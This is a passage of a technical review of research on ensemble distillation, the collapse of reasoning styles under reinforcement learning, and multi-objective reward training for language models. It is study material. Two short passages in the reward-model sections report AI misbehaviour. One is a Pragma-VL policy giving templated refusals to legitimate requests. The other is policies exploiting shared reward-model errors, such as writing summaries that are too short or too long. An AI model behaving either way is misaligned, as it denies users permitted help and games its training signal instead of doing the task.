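Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, found a more basic obstacle, which is that the members of an ensemble give nearly identical predictions on their training images because modern classifiers make almost no errors there. Developers usually distil on those same images, so a student with a separate output for each member can match them all almost perfectly without learning how they differ on new images.

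To address this, they altered the training images so that the members disagreed. For each image, they picked one member and a random direction in its outputs, calculated which pixel change would move the outputs in that direction, and applied a very small version of that change. The other members usually responded differently to the altered image. Random noise of the same size didn't produce this disagreement, because most random changes to an image are irrelevant to its class.

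The student in these experiments was a BatchEnsemble, a network whose members share nearly all their weights and differ only in a few multipliers per layer. Nam and colleagues scored it by the number of separately trained networks that would make an equally good ensemble. With four teachers on CIFAR-100, the student scored 1.6 after ordinary member-by-member distillation and 3.3 after distillation with the altered images. Its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.9%, close to the ensemble's 82.5%. With eight teachers on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 2.4 to 3.0, still far below eight.

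The score depends on how good the combined prediction is and doesn't directly measure disagreement, so Nam and colleagues also computed the average KL divergence between pairs of student members on test images. The divergence was very low after ordinary distillation and clearly higher after training on the altered images. But more disagreement isn't always useful. When they altered the images specifically to cause errors, the CIFAR-10 student's accuracy fell to 93.3%, compared with 94.0% for ordinary distillation.

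In a sequel, *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022) altered the inputs so that the teachers disagreed while the student's members still agreed. This directed training towards the differences the student had yet to learn. After training, they averaged the student's members into one ordinary network. The averaged network also had a low loss because they had kept the members' multipliers close together throughout training.

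With four teachers on CIFAR-100, the averaged network reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for ordinary distillation and 81.4% for the ensemble. It also did slightly better than a student that kept its members separate (79.6%), and it was faster to run. But the final network has a single output, so it provides no measure of disagreement. The teachers' disagreement was used only in training, where it improved the student's predictions.

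The averaged network remained overconfident on damaged images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Its accuracy on them was 51.4%, about the same as the ensemble's 51.1%, but its calibration error (the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) was 21 percentage points, compared with 11 for the ensemble.

### Gaining accuracy without close imitation

These methods assume that a student with a suitable output and data can learn to imitate its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by measuring a student's accuracy separately from its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it and its teacher choose the same answer.

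Stanton and colleagues' main teacher was an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-100, and the student had the same design as one member. They tried many ways of varying the training images, and the best gave 86% agreement with the teacher on test images. This figure overstates how closely the student imitated the teacher, because two good classifiers often agree by both being right. As a control, they trained students on the predictions of a different, independently trained teacher. In many cases, those students agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own students did.

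The student's lack of capacity wasn't the main reason for low fidelity, since fidelity was also low when a single network was distilled into another of identical design. Adding artificial images increased the student's agreement with its teacher on new images but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training data.

Optimisation was a large part of the problem. In a simplified experiment that distilled a small network into another with the same architecture, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Perfect agreement was possible, because the teacher's weights would also have worked in the student. Stanton and colleagues tested whether training could find this solution from nearby by starting the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training settled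 on a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%.

A student can therefore lose its teacher's behaviour even if the objective would preserve it. The problem might be smaller for domain specialists that share a trained checkpoint with the student, because the student then starts much closer to its teachers. Stanton and colleagues didn't test that case, but they found that giving the teacher and student the same *random* starting weights made no difference to fidelity.

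Poor imitation sometimes improved accuracy. When a single network taught another of the same design, the student could outperform its teacher, which would be impossible if it copied every prediction. When the teacher was an ensemble, students that imitated it more closely were generally more accurate. The student that imitated it most closely was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

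In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) re-examined these results by varying the amount of data. They trained pairs of students on the same fraction of the teacher's training set, one with the correct labels and the other with the teacher's predictions. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy by 25.5 points with a tenth of the data, but only 2.1 with all of it.

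Across dataset sizes, students that gained more accuracy from distillation also gained more fidelity, although fidelity never reached 100%. Lanzillotta and colleagues present this as a revision of Stanton and colleagues' conclusion. The two findings are compatible, because a student with little data has much to learn from its teacher, while a student with the full dataset can do well without imitating it closely. Their experiments used a single teacher with the same architecture as the student, so they don't measure how much of an ensemble's disagreement a student can learn.

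In a measurement relevant to diversity, Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the internal features of six CIFAR-10 students with different starting weights, three distilled and three trained on labels. Pairs of distilled students were much more alike than any other pair. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results on combined students, but it may not apply to language models. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' language experiments, a distilled student's features were often less like the teacher's than those of a student trained directly on text.

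### Drawing simulated members

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, returned to the idea of predicting a distribution, but without the Dirichlet. They model the raw output of each member on an input x as

f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · z.

The student network computes μ(x), the members' average output, and Φ(x), a set of numbers that describes how members tend to differ on x. A vector z (a matrix when there are several classes) identifies each member. To simulate a new member, the user draws z from a standard normal distribution and uses the same z for every input, so the simulated member behaves consistently. Hydra instead learns a fixed set of heads.

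Park and colleagues argue that one-to-one methods lose uncertainty because smaller networks vary less than larger ones and sharing weights reduces the variation further. Drawing z at random restores some of that variation. They tested this on regression problems, where each method gives a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. For Boston house prices, the original ensemble's ranges contained the true value 96.1% of the time, Hydra's 90.0% and the new method's 92.4%. A set of student networks that shared no weights came closest to the ensemble, at 94.1%. The pattern was the same for concrete strength, so weight sharing may well cause more of the loss than network size does, at least on these two small datasets.

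On CIFAR-100, the new student was 79.7% accurate, compared with 77.4% for Hydra and 81.4% for the ensemble. Its calibration error was 9.5 points, lower than Hydra's 12.7 but much higher than the ensemble's 1.4. A more recent Dirichlet method had a lower calibration error of 7.4 points but was only 67.6% accurate.

Park and colleagues also distilled language models. They fine-tuned four copies of RoBERTa, released in 2019, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The student was DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of the same model. All three tasks required a yes-or-no answer, such as whether one sentence follows from another.

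| Task | System | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Ensemble | 75.1% | 17.7 |
| | Hydra | 62.8% | 23.3 |
| | Latent factor student | 67.1% | 9.7 |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | Ensemble | 68.0% | 9.1 |
| | Hydra | 65.1% | 26.3 |
| | Latent factor student | 66.2% | 16.0 |

The latent factor student beat Hydra on both measures in both tasks. But on the first task it was also better calibrated than the ensemble it imitated, so its lower error can't mean that it reproduced the ensemble's uncertainty. These scores assess the combined prediction, so they give only indirect evidence about disagreement. Yes-or-no classifiers also provide no evidence about whether different lines of reasoning survive.

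### How much disagreement language models have to lose

A distilled student can lose only the disagreement that its teachers had. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement among language models changes with size, though their main experiments involved no distillation. They defined disagreement as how much combining the models' predictions lowers the average loss. Their data came from 72 comparisons of public models and a family of small models they trained themselves.

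Disagreement fell slowly with model size, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20. Models ten times larger disagreed 17% to 37% less. Errors that all the models shared fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the remaining avoidable error. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model.

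Disagreement also gave information that a single model's entropy did not. For the larger public models, it was better than entropy at identifying contexts where a model's predictions were far from those of a stronger reference model. Losing this signal in a student with one output could therefore matter more as models grow.

The amount of disagreement depends heavily on the models' shared history. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained several copies of a partly trained model on the same remaining data in different orders. If b/T is the fraction of training that the copies shared, the proportion of disagreement lost, relative to fully independent models, was about

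0.857 · (b/T)^0.445.

Copies that separated halfway through training lost about 63% of the disagreement. The formula predicts a loss of about 82% for copies that separate with a tenth of training left. Training only LoRA additions from a late checkpoint left a quarter to half as much disagreement as training all the weights from that point.

The four RoBERTa classifiers in Park and colleagues' experiment were LoRA versions of one model, so they may have had little disagreement for a student to preserve. Domain specialists also share most of their training, but the formula doesn't apply to them directly. They train on different data after they separate, which should make them differ more than training on the same data in a different order would.

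Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also rewarded models for disagreeing during training. Disagreement rose at every size, but the individual models became worse, which largely cancelled the extra gain from combining more varied models. They measured disagreement about the next token, but two models can disagree about a word while solving a problem by the same method.

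## Experiments with reasoning styles planted in the training data

Researchers can track whole reasoning methods, rather than single words, by training a language model on a known mixture of styles, such as solutions in prose and solutions in code. They then train the model further and count how often each style appears in its answers.

### One format takes over

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had learned from. The training data combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM gives every solution as a Python function with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains solutions in ordinary prose. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and rewarded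 every correct final answer equally, whatever format the solution used.

In the featured run, a 150-million-parameter model that had learned all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass through the GSM8K questions. Its accuracy rose most during the switch. Majority accuracy over 64 samples, which counts a question as solved if the most common answer is correct, rose by about 5%. Pass@64 fell towards the end of training, so the model became more reliable on a slightly narrower range of problems.

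The format that came to dominate was usually the one in which the starting model was most accurate, even if another format was more common. When the data contained TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting model gave 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's came to dominate. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's came to dominate and the model ended up less accurate. Neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy explains why the outcomes differed.

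Which format won also depended on model size. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the same three datasets converged on prose, although prose was initially its rarest format and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in prose. The theoretical paper *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats reinforcement learning as a choice among reasoning patterns whose success rates stay fixed. On that assumption, a format that started out rarer and less accurate should have lost, so success rates probably changed during training.

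A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety. With a coefficient of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.001, the featured model still preferred TinyGSM's format but kept some prose answers. Its pass@1 was about the same, and its pass@64 no longer fell. Results with no penalty were similar to those at 0.001. These runs used the PPO algorithm. With GRPO, another common algorithm, the model converged on TinyGSM's format even at 0.01.

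Correct answers keep their original proportions at the exact optimum of a penalised reward, so the collapse must come either from how training proceeds or from the network being unable to represent that optimum.

A model can also learn from a format that it doesn't end up using in its answers. A one-billion-parameter model trained on both TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 converged on prose, but it was more accurate on GSM8K than models trained on TinyGSM alone or on prose solutions without TinyGSM. This is only suggestive, because the mixtures also differed in their amount of data.

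### How rewards shift the mixture

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler task in which the shift is easy to calculate. The model must multiply a list of numbers, each 1 or −1. A share p of the training examples write out the running product at every step, and the rest give only the answer. Networks quickly learn the long style, but for long lists they can't learn to produce the answer in one step, so their short answers are guesses.

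Ordinary next-token training preserved the mixture of long and short answers. The model wrote long answers with probability p, and its accuracy was (1 + p)/2, because long answers were always right and short ones were right half the time. With p = 0.25, this formula gives 62.5%.

Suppose the developer now trains the model only on its own correct answers. Long answers make up 25% of all answers but 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 40% of the correct ones. If the model learns that proportion and the developer repeats the procedure, the share rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, because the odds of a long answer double each round. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against the long style. In their experiments with lists of 50 numbers, reinforcement learning quickly raised the model's accuracy from chance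 to 100% when the model always chose the most likely token.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out how this affects any feature that an answer may have, such as being written in code. If a group of G answers contains n correct ones, and the feature appears in k⁺ correct and k⁻ wrong answers, the push towards the feature is proportional to

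k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose four of eight answers use code and four use prose, and three of the code answers and one of the prose answers are correct. The push towards code is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, and the push towards prose is −0.5. If the two styles are equally accurate on a question, neither gains on average, but if one stays more accurate, every update favours it.

A style can also spread to questions where it has no advantage. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a "winner-take-all" effect, in which reinforcement learning spreads strategies from easily solved problems to other problems. This would help explain why a model converges on one format even if another works better on some questions.

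### One style per problem, or both

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the training data are an important cause of lost coverage. Some training examples contain what they call forks in the road, points in a solution where several continuations are possible and nothing in the preceding text explains the one used. They hypothesize that a model trained on such examples may learn to choose by irrelevant cues and become confident in its choices.

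The test used a puzzle in which equations link variables into two chains that start from the same known value. Only one chain leads to the target variable. A forward solution starts from the known value, which requires choosing a chain immediately. Looking ahead would reveal the right chain, but the examples don't show that search. A reverse solution starts from the target and substitutes backwards, so it doesn't require a choice.

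The experiments used two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, trained on 6,400 examples for up to 16 epochs, or passes through the data. With reverse solutions, pass@k quickly became nearly perfect for every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. By the end of training, the models were highly confident in their choice of chain, whether it was right or wrong. Listing the same equations in a different order could change which chain they chose.

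In a control, the solutions kept the forward order but began with a sentence naming the variables the target depends on and the chain to follow. Coverage no longer fell, and after 16 epochs the Qwen model had a pass@1 of 0.93 and a pass@32 of 1.00. This rules out the direction of the solution as the cause. However, only one chain in each puzzle is correct, so the models that lost coverage did so by becoming confident in wrong guesses rather than by dropping a valid method.

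The comparison of prose and code bears more directly on whether several valid styles survive. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on GSM8K questions with a 50:50 mixture of prose solutions from OpenMathInstruct2 and code solutions from OpenMathInstruct1. In one arrangement, each problem had a solution in only one style, while in the other, every problem had solutions in both.

When each training problem had only one style, pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@k for large k rose at first and then fell sharply. The model ended up answering any given test question almost always in code or almost always in prose. When each training problem had both styles, the model continued to use both on the same question, and pass@k fell only slightly. A larger model, Olmo-7B, showed the same pattern.

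The model trained on one style per problem still used both styles across different questions, but its answers to any single question became less varied. This apparent specialisation had little value, because the style of each training example had nothing to do with the problem. Training on both styles also gave the model two different solutions to each problem, which might itself have helped to preserve coverage, even if both solutions had been in prose.

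Repeated training on the same examples may be necessary for this kind of collapse. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiment, each list of numbers also came with only one style, chosen at random, but next-token training preserved the mixture of styles. Their model received new lists in every batch, so it had little chance to associate particular lists with a style. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, coverage fell in later epochs, after the models had seen the same examples several times.

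Nguyen and colleagues also looked for forks in models that other developers had released. DeepSeek made its R1-distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of two larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. V3 mostly works straight through to an answer, while R1 often backtracks to check or revise earlier steps. The distilled models could do either, and the first word of the reasoning largely determined which. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" triggered backtracking, longer responses and better results on mathematics benchmarks. Across different opening words, accuracy varied by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

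When no style was forced, these models often used the less suitable one. On addition in unfamiliar number bases, they usually reasoned linearly, and forcing them to start with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. In one example, a distilled Llama model added 66 and 50 in base 7 and got 116, but with "Okay" it found the correct answer, 146. On questions about capital cities, long reasoning made the answers worse. A small distilled Qwen model that started with "The" correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece, but when it started with "Okay", its reasoning led it to answer Thessaloniki.

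Both styles therefore survived distillation into one model, but the model was poor at choosing between them. The comparison did not vary the training data, so it can't show whether the data's arrangement caused the poor choices.

### Does the algorithm or the data cause the collapse?

Nguyen and colleagues also applied GRPO to models that had trained for one epoch on the chain puzzle. Coverage fell for models trained on forward solutions but not for those trained on reverse ones. They took this as evidence that the drop depends on the data as well as the algorithm. But the comparison can't show that GRPO preserves variety when the data are well arranged, because reverse solutions have no alternative paths to lose.

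Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *ARM*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 10,800 questions, each with solutions in four formats: a direct answer, a short explanation, code, and long reasoning. After this stage the models used all four formats, so the arrangement preserved variety, as it had for Nguyen and colleagues. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then made them converge on long reasoning, the most accurate format, within about ten steps. Giving every question solutions in all the styles therefore doesn't preserve variety through reinforcement learning.

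Wu and colleagues countered the collapse by modifying GRPO. They multiplied the reward for each answer by G/F, where G is the size of the group and F is the number of its answers in the same format. If a group of eight contained only one code answer and it was correct, that answer would initially earn eight times the normal reward. The bonus shrank to nothing by the end of training. The resulting models used short formats on easy questions and long reasoning on hard ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 73.2% for ordinary GRPO, and it generated about a third fewer tokens. *ARM2* (2025), a follow-up covering images and executable code, reports the same collapse under GRPO and also counters it by giving rarer formats larger rewards.

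Reinforcement learning does not always drive a model to a single style, even without such a bonus. The clearest example is *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), which uses problems in arithmetic modulo 11 with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Evaluation problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. A forward strategy takes the operations in order, and a backward strategy undoes them from the end. Either strategy can solve both kinds of problem, but the forward one is much easier for evaluation and the backward one for inversion.

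They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of one strategy or both. In the mixed set, each problem had a solution using one of the two strategies, chosen at random. They then applied GRPO on harder problems. The table gives pass@1 on those problems.

| Strategies in the examples | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Inversion, after | Evaluation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 96.0% | 11.6% |
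| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 11.0% | 99.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Within about 40 steps, the mixed model learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. When 90% of the problems in the reinforcement learning stage were evaluation problems, about 90% of its solutions used forward reasoning, and it still solved nearly all the problems. A researcher who looked only at those totals might have concluded that one strategy was taking over.

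The mixed model therefore specialised more across inputs but varied less on any one input, because it now used one strategy for each problem. The result also depended on the training settings. At a learning rate five times higher, the mixed model's reward ended between 51% and 54% in three of four settings, about what a model with one strategy achieves. It may have collapsed onto a single strategy in those runs, but the test recorded only the reward.

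| Experiment | Styles in the examples | After training on the examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Separate sets of solved problems | Several formats | One format |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | One per input, always new inputs | Original proportions | Mostly the long style |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One per problem | One style on each question | Not tested |
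| Nguyen and colleagues | Both for every problem | Both styles on each question | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | All four for every problem | All four formats | Mostly long reasoning |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | One per problem, at random | Both strategies | The better strategy for each type of problem |

Both the data and the algorithm can cause a collapse in reasoning styles. During training on examples, the arrangement of the data largely determines whether the model keeps several styles for the same question. During reinforcement learning, differences in reward remove variety even from a model that has kept it. The model seems to end up with one style for each type of problem, rather than one overall, if different styles earn more reward on different problems and the model can tell those problems apart.

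How far a model shifts towards one format also depends on the training algorithm. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which repeatedly trains the original model on correct answers from its latest version. With the same starting models, it caused only a mild shift, probably because it restarted from the original model each time, but it was less accurate than PPO.

All these models are small by current standards, and the winning format in *Echo Chamber* changed between 150 million and one billion parameters, so the experiments don't show which styles a much larger model would keep. The training data also mixed only two to four styles. With hundreds of overlapping styles, the outcome might be less clear-cut, and some styles could survive in part. Format is also only a rough guide to method, since a Python function and a paragraph of prose may do the same calculation, while two Python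 functions may solve a problem in different ways.

### Changes beyond reweighting styles

A collapse onto one style might suggest that reinforcement learning only strengthens a model's existing preferences. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where every legal move can be listed and its probability compared before and after training. They trained models on human games, then on examples of written analysis, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct move at each turn.

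If training only strengthened existing preferences, each move's new probability would be proportional to its old probability raised to some power α above 1, with the same α in every position. For a 50-million-parameter model, the best single α after 750 steps was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the change in move probabilities. When α was fitted separately for each position, the middle half of the values ranged from 1.14 to 2.81.

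On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured. These opposing effects help explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models.

The entropy of the model's move choices fell from 1.370 to 0.705, while the average token entropy of its written analysis fell only from 0.536 to 0.492. Measuring only token entropy would have missed most of the narrowing. Each position had only one correct move, so the study shows how probability shifts among options but not whether several good methods survive.

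Reinforcement learning can also produce procedures that a model rarely or never used before. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model on chains of simple rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On hard problems, working one step at a time would exceed this limit, so the model needs shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

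Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It kept discovering valid shortcuts throughout training and increasingly reused old ones, so its range of procedures grew. A model trained only on its own correct solutions improved faster at first, then levelled off. It tried many shortcuts too, but most were invalid, because this method trains the model to copy every step of a solution that happens to reach the right answer.

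Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no such novelty. Their model learned to link several problems together only if the earlier examples had included some linked problems. The starting data may explain the difference. The rewriting model had already learned to chain simple steps, and Abdulsalam and colleagues found that whether shortcuts emerged depended on how pretraining had organised those steps.

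### Are lost styles suppressed or erased?

Changing how the model starts an answer may bring back a style that has only become unlikely, but the developer would have to teach the style again if training has erased it.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and EvoLM-1B on a set of mathematics solutions. With ordinary sampling, coverage on GSM8K rose and then fell as training continued. They then picked the first token of each answer at random from the model's eight most likely choices and let the model continue normally, which recovered much of the lost coverage. The Qwen model's pass@64 was 0.92 after one epoch and 0.91 after eight, which indicates that few problems had become unsolvable. They conclude that training had suppressed alternative approaches rather than eliminated them.

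They also compared this method with raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely throughout an answer. Varying only the first token had a large advantage early in training but a small one by the end, when the lost coverage mattered most. After eight epochs, the Qwen model's pass@8 was 0.73 with varied first tokens and 0.72 at a temperature of 1.3. EvoLM's pass@64 was 0.79 with varied first tokens and 0.80 at the higher temperature. The evidence that the models could still solve the problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that the first token had been preventing them from doing so. These scores also don't show that the recovered solutions used different methods.

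Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained with a bonus for rare formats, could still use all four planted formats on request. Its average accuracy was 74.5% when it was forced to use long reasoning, 67.5% with code and 65.9% with short explanations. But the bonus was designed to preserve the formats, so the result doesn't show what remains after an ordinary collapse. A more direct test would be to make a collapsed model, such as the 150-million-parameter one in *Echo Chamber*, start its answers in a format it no longer chooses and measure how many problems it can still solve.

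*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that stopping Olmo 3 models from writing out their reasoning made their answers less accurate without restoring diversity. This is consistent with the first-token results, because removing the reasoning also removes steps the model needs to reach an answer, while changing the first token leaves it free to reason in another way. Another possible remedy is to interpolate between a model's earlier and later weights, which doesn't require changing how the model starts its answers.

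## Experiments with several objectives in one model

In most of the experiments with planted styles, reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. Developers of assistants usually have several objectives, such as helpfulness, safety and brevity, and different groups of users may want a different balance between them. A model trained for all of these objectives may give every user the same compromise, or it may keep a range of behaviours that users can choose from by stating how much each objective matters. Testing the model at only one balance can't distinguish between these outcomes.

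### Adding the rewards together

The simplest method is to score each answer on every objective, add the weighted scores and train on the total. The developer chooses each objective's weight before training, so the result is a single compromise between the objectives. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, showed that the usual algorithm also discards information about the objectives during training.

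GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two answers, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one point, the totals are (0, 1). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the training signal is (−0.71, +0.71). If the second answer earns both points, the totals are (0, 2), but the signal is the same because the mean and standard deviation also double. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales the sums over the whole batch.

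| Answer 1 meets | Answer 2 meets | Totals | GRPO signal | GDPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Correctness only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, +0.71) | (−0.71, +0.71) |
| Neither | Format only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, +0.71) | (−0.71, +0.71) |
| Neither | Both | (0, 2) | (−0.71, +0.71) | (−1.41, +1.41) |
| Correctness only | Format only | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

GDPO therefore distinguishes meeting two objectives from meeting one, but in this example it doesn't show which one the answer met. Liu and colleagues also say GDPO gives a non-zero signal for three answers with equal totals, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) across them and the other is (0, 0, 1). With equal weights this is wrong, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. But in larger groups GDPO gives more credit for meeting an objective that few other answers meet, so the signal can carry some information about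 which objective was met.

The method still helped. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also trained a small DeepSeek-R1 model to solve mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens. Before this training, its accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, was 29.8%, and 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. GRPO cut the overlong answers to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut them to 6.5%, with accuracy at 29.4%.

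In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) tested the same normalisation in their own method and found that it didn't always help. It improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness for all four models tested, but improved the trade-off between solving mathematics problems and following instructions for only two of the four. On the task of rewriting comments to hide personal details, it made the trade-off worse for both models tested.

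The weights a developer assigns to the objectives also don't reliably set the balance between them. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the small DeepSeek-R1 model earned the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. With a larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

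### Reward heads and reward ensembles

Qualities such as helpfulness have no automatic check, so developers train a reward model on human preferences to score them. The reward model can have a separate head for each objective on a shared body. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compared this design with a single-head reward model for training a policy that answers questions about images. With the single head, the policy fell far below its starting performance and gave templated refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. Separate heads avoided that failure, but their scores were still combined into one number before being used to train the policy.

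The objectives may also overlap by design. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines a head for overall preference with heads for particular attributes, and its theory assumes that the overall score tends to rise with the combined attribute scores. This assumption seems plausible for clarity and accuracy, but less so for objectives that conflict.

Developers also build ensembles of reward models for a single objective, because a policy trained on one reward model learns to exploit that model's mistakes. In an early test, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best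 of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

Reward model ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they came from the same one, and both kinds beat single reward models. Neither kind stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all the members made. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long.

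Two later papers help explain this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's members share a bias, the resulting policy converges to the one that best fits the biased average, no matter how many members there are. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of open models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. The members of an ensemble built on one base model therefore probably share that model's biases.

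### Whether heads on a shared body grow alike

Heads that share one model have even more in common than separate models with the same pretraining. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), an ensemble of reward heads sits on a frozen Gemma model with about two billion parameters. The heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest measurement of how much such heads differ, using image classifiers. When several heads shared the same input and the same body, their predictions were nearly identical on every CIFAR-10 test image. Giving each head its own final block of layers made them disagree more. The paper's own method fed the network several different images at once during training, and each head classified only one of them. The heads then relied on separate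 parts of the body and disagreed as much as independently trained networks.

In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) attribute the similarity to the heads receiving the same features, labels and loss. They trained heads to classify clear satellite images correctly but to disagree on blurred ones. Three bodies with five such heads each then matched or beat five full networks at detecting unfamiliar images in two datasets, with about 38% fewer parameters.

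Reward models use related remedies. *RewardUQ* (2026) penalises each head for moving away from its random starting weights, and *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) combines the trainable heads with a fixed random network. Training heads on their average output has the opposite effect. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) explains that the error is then shared across the heads, so their gradients no longer differ.

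The best evidence on heads that write text comes from *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026), which used up to 16 policy heads on one language model and gave each head its own random weighting of the training data. In the best run of a test with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a normalised measure of the heads' divergence nearly reached its maximum within the first 5% of training, then declined slowly as the heads moved towards a single policy. Menet and colleagues see this as useful because the heads explore different answers early and converge on good ones later. The heads were less diverse when they were all trained on the same data or had fewer trainable parameters.

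In POETS all the heads were trained on the same reward, which favours convergence. Heads trained for safety and helpfulness might stay further apart because their targets differ, but there seems to be no direct evidence on what happens to them after consolidation. A suitable experiment would train policy heads for separate objectives, distil or merge them into one output, and measure which behaviours remain available. In Hydra, the heads almost always agreed although each imitated a different ensemble member. This suggests that separate targets aren't enough to keep heads apart if the targets rarely differ on the training data.

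### Interpolating separately trained policies

Developers can keep a range available by training a separate policy for each objective and combining the weights only when a user states a preference. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start every policy from the same checkpoint and train each on one reward. For a user who gives objective i the weight λ_i, the combined model has the parameters

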